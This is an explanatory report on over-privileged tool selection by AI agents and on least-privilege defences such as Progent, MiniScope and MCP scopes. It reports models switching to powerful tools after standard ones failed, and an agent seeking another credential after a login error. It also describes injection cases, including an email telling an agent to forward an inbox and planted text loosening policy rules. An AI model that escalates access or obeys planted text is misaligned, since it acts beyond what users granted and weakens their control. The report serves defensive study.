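GPT-5.2 used powerful tools more often when standard tools failed. In Yang and colleagues' test, the first call to each standard tool returned a temporary error. The model began with a powerful tool in only five scenarios. In 13 scenarios it switched to one after a single standard tool failed, and in 35 it switched after two failed. The PocketOS agent behaved similarly when a login error led it to look for another credential.

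A plain instruction helps. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the scenarios in October. One group of runs told the agent to follow least privilege and to retry a failed tool before using a stronger one. Another also labelled each tool with its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The table shows the five larger models:

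| Model | Used a powerful tool: no guidance | With instruction | With instruction and labels | Finished without one: no guidance | With instruction | With instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 69% | 57% | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77% | 54% | 39% | 19% | 40% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 63% | 67% | 51% | 4% | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 5% | 2% | 51% | 69% | 66% |
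| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 2% | 3% | 12% | 30% | 20% |

These rates are higher than Yang and colleagues' because they also count agents that tried all three standard tools before turning to a powerful one. Those agents still used a more powerful tool than they needed, since every standard tool worked on the second attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6's low completion rate is more reassuring, because the model usually tried the standard tools, reported that they had failed and stopped.

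Labels without the instruction mostly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. In a smaller test on Qwen3-30B, labels that gave only "read", "write" or "administer" made no difference, while low, medium and high cost bands reduced premature switching. MCP's yes-or-no hints are about as coarse as the labels that made no difference, so they may not affect agents' choices either. Parkinson and colleagues found no study of whether agents take those hints into account.

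Training can also change this habit. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to treat powerful tools as a last resort, which cut its rate of premature use from 65% to 27% with little loss of general ability. Ordinary safety training didn't have this effect. One Qwen model chose excessive tools more often after it was trained to refuse harmful requests. This is understandable, because changing an employee's manager is an acceptable request and the model has no reason to refuse it.

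### Objections to limits for each task

Some requests don't specify which permissions the agent needs. If a user says "do what Alice's email asks", the necessary permissions depend on text that an outsider may have written. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often on requests of this kind, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that useful agents need authority that can change during a task. Progent lets the rules expand with approval. In its developers' example, Alice's list includes a summary on Slack, and a later email tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The solver classifies both as expansions but can't tell which is legitimate, so someone has to make that judgment before approving either one.

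Models also make mistakes when they write policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text could lead Progent's update step to loosen the rules. The solver flags such expansions, which addresses the concern if someone reviews them. It doesn't help when the first set of rules is already too broad, because it compares new rules only with old ones, not with the task. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the rules were sometimes too loose and sometimes too strict. They allowed 676 attacks and blocked between 25% and 77% of the write calls that agents attempted under attack.

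MiniScope's solver doesn't make such errors, but it works from the agent's plan without checking whether the task requires each step. If the agent plans an unnecessary deletion, MiniScope correctly calculates the scope for deleting and asks the user to grant it.

An agent can still do harm with a permitted tool, such as by sending the wrong thing in an email. MiniScope doesn't try to prevent misuse within a scope the user has granted. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding limits on inputs, such as allowing only one Slack channel, but left them out by default because more detailed questions could tire users. Progent can restrict who receives a message but can't check whether the message is appropriate. Its developers also exclude from its scope attacks that sway a legitimate choice, such as planted text that persuades an agent to book a particular hotel. CaMeL comes closest to solving the problem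 because its labels can stop private data from reaching the wrong reader, but the second model can still be tricked into returning a false total.

The remaining objection is that people tire of approval prompts. Shi, He and colleagues report that only 6% of Progent's rule changes on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. In MiniScope's simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A simulated careful user saw a quarter as many prompts as with separate approval for each function. Language models generated the requests, and the simulated users were fixed rules or another model. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so a simulation can't establish that real people would read the remaining prompts.

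### What official guidance asks for

MiniScope comes closest to testing MCP's advice to start with few scopes and add others as needed, because it starts with no permissions and asks before adding each one. The paper measured the number of requests and the delay, but not the harm avoided.

The MCP specification also requires servers to take account of scopes that include other scopes. Zhu and colleagues found that scope names don't reliably show which scopes include others. According to their analysis of the documentation, `Mail.ReadWrite` in Microsoft's Outlook doesn't include everything that `Mail.Read` allows, despite its name. A developer who relied on the names could therefore accept a token that lacks a needed permission.

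Government guidance is older and more general. The US standards agency NIST lists least privilege as control AC-6 in its security catalogue, SP 800-53. *Permission Denied* (2026) turns that control and several others into a benchmark, Boundary-Bench. The operating system restricts a coding agent's network access, files and privileges without notifying the agent, and the benchmark measures how the agent's success and costs change. A company can use the results to see how much work it would lose to the restrictions, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many attacks they prevent.

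Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and narrowly defined roles may access or change data when nobody intended it to. None of the experiments above compares agents that have their own accounts with agents that use a user's account.

OWASP, a security nonprofit, publishes a Top 10 list of security risks for MCP. In *Where Does MCP Security End?*, Krakauer and Schaad (2026) sorted these risks by who can fix them: the server's developer, the operator of a gateway between servers, or only the protocol's designers. They also rated their confidence in each remedy. They gave a high rating to checks that reject expired tokens because a developer can test them fully. Server logs got a medium rating because one server's logs can't fully capture an attack that crosses several servers. Filters for planted instructions got a low rating because an attacker can always rephrase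 the instructions.

The two researchers tried this scheme on one company's file-transfer server. The high-confidence controls worked as predicted, and the low-confidence ones failed for reasons that changes to the server's code couldn't fix. The study covered a single case, relied on an observer who also took part in the work, and produced no attack rates. It supports sorting the controls by confidence more than it tests the OWASP list.

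Researchers haven't agreed on how to test such guidance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes measuring the attacks prevented, along with wrongly refused calls, the burden on users, delay and the quality of audit records. By that standard, the evidence is incomplete because it doesn't cover delay for Progent or attacks for MiniScope.
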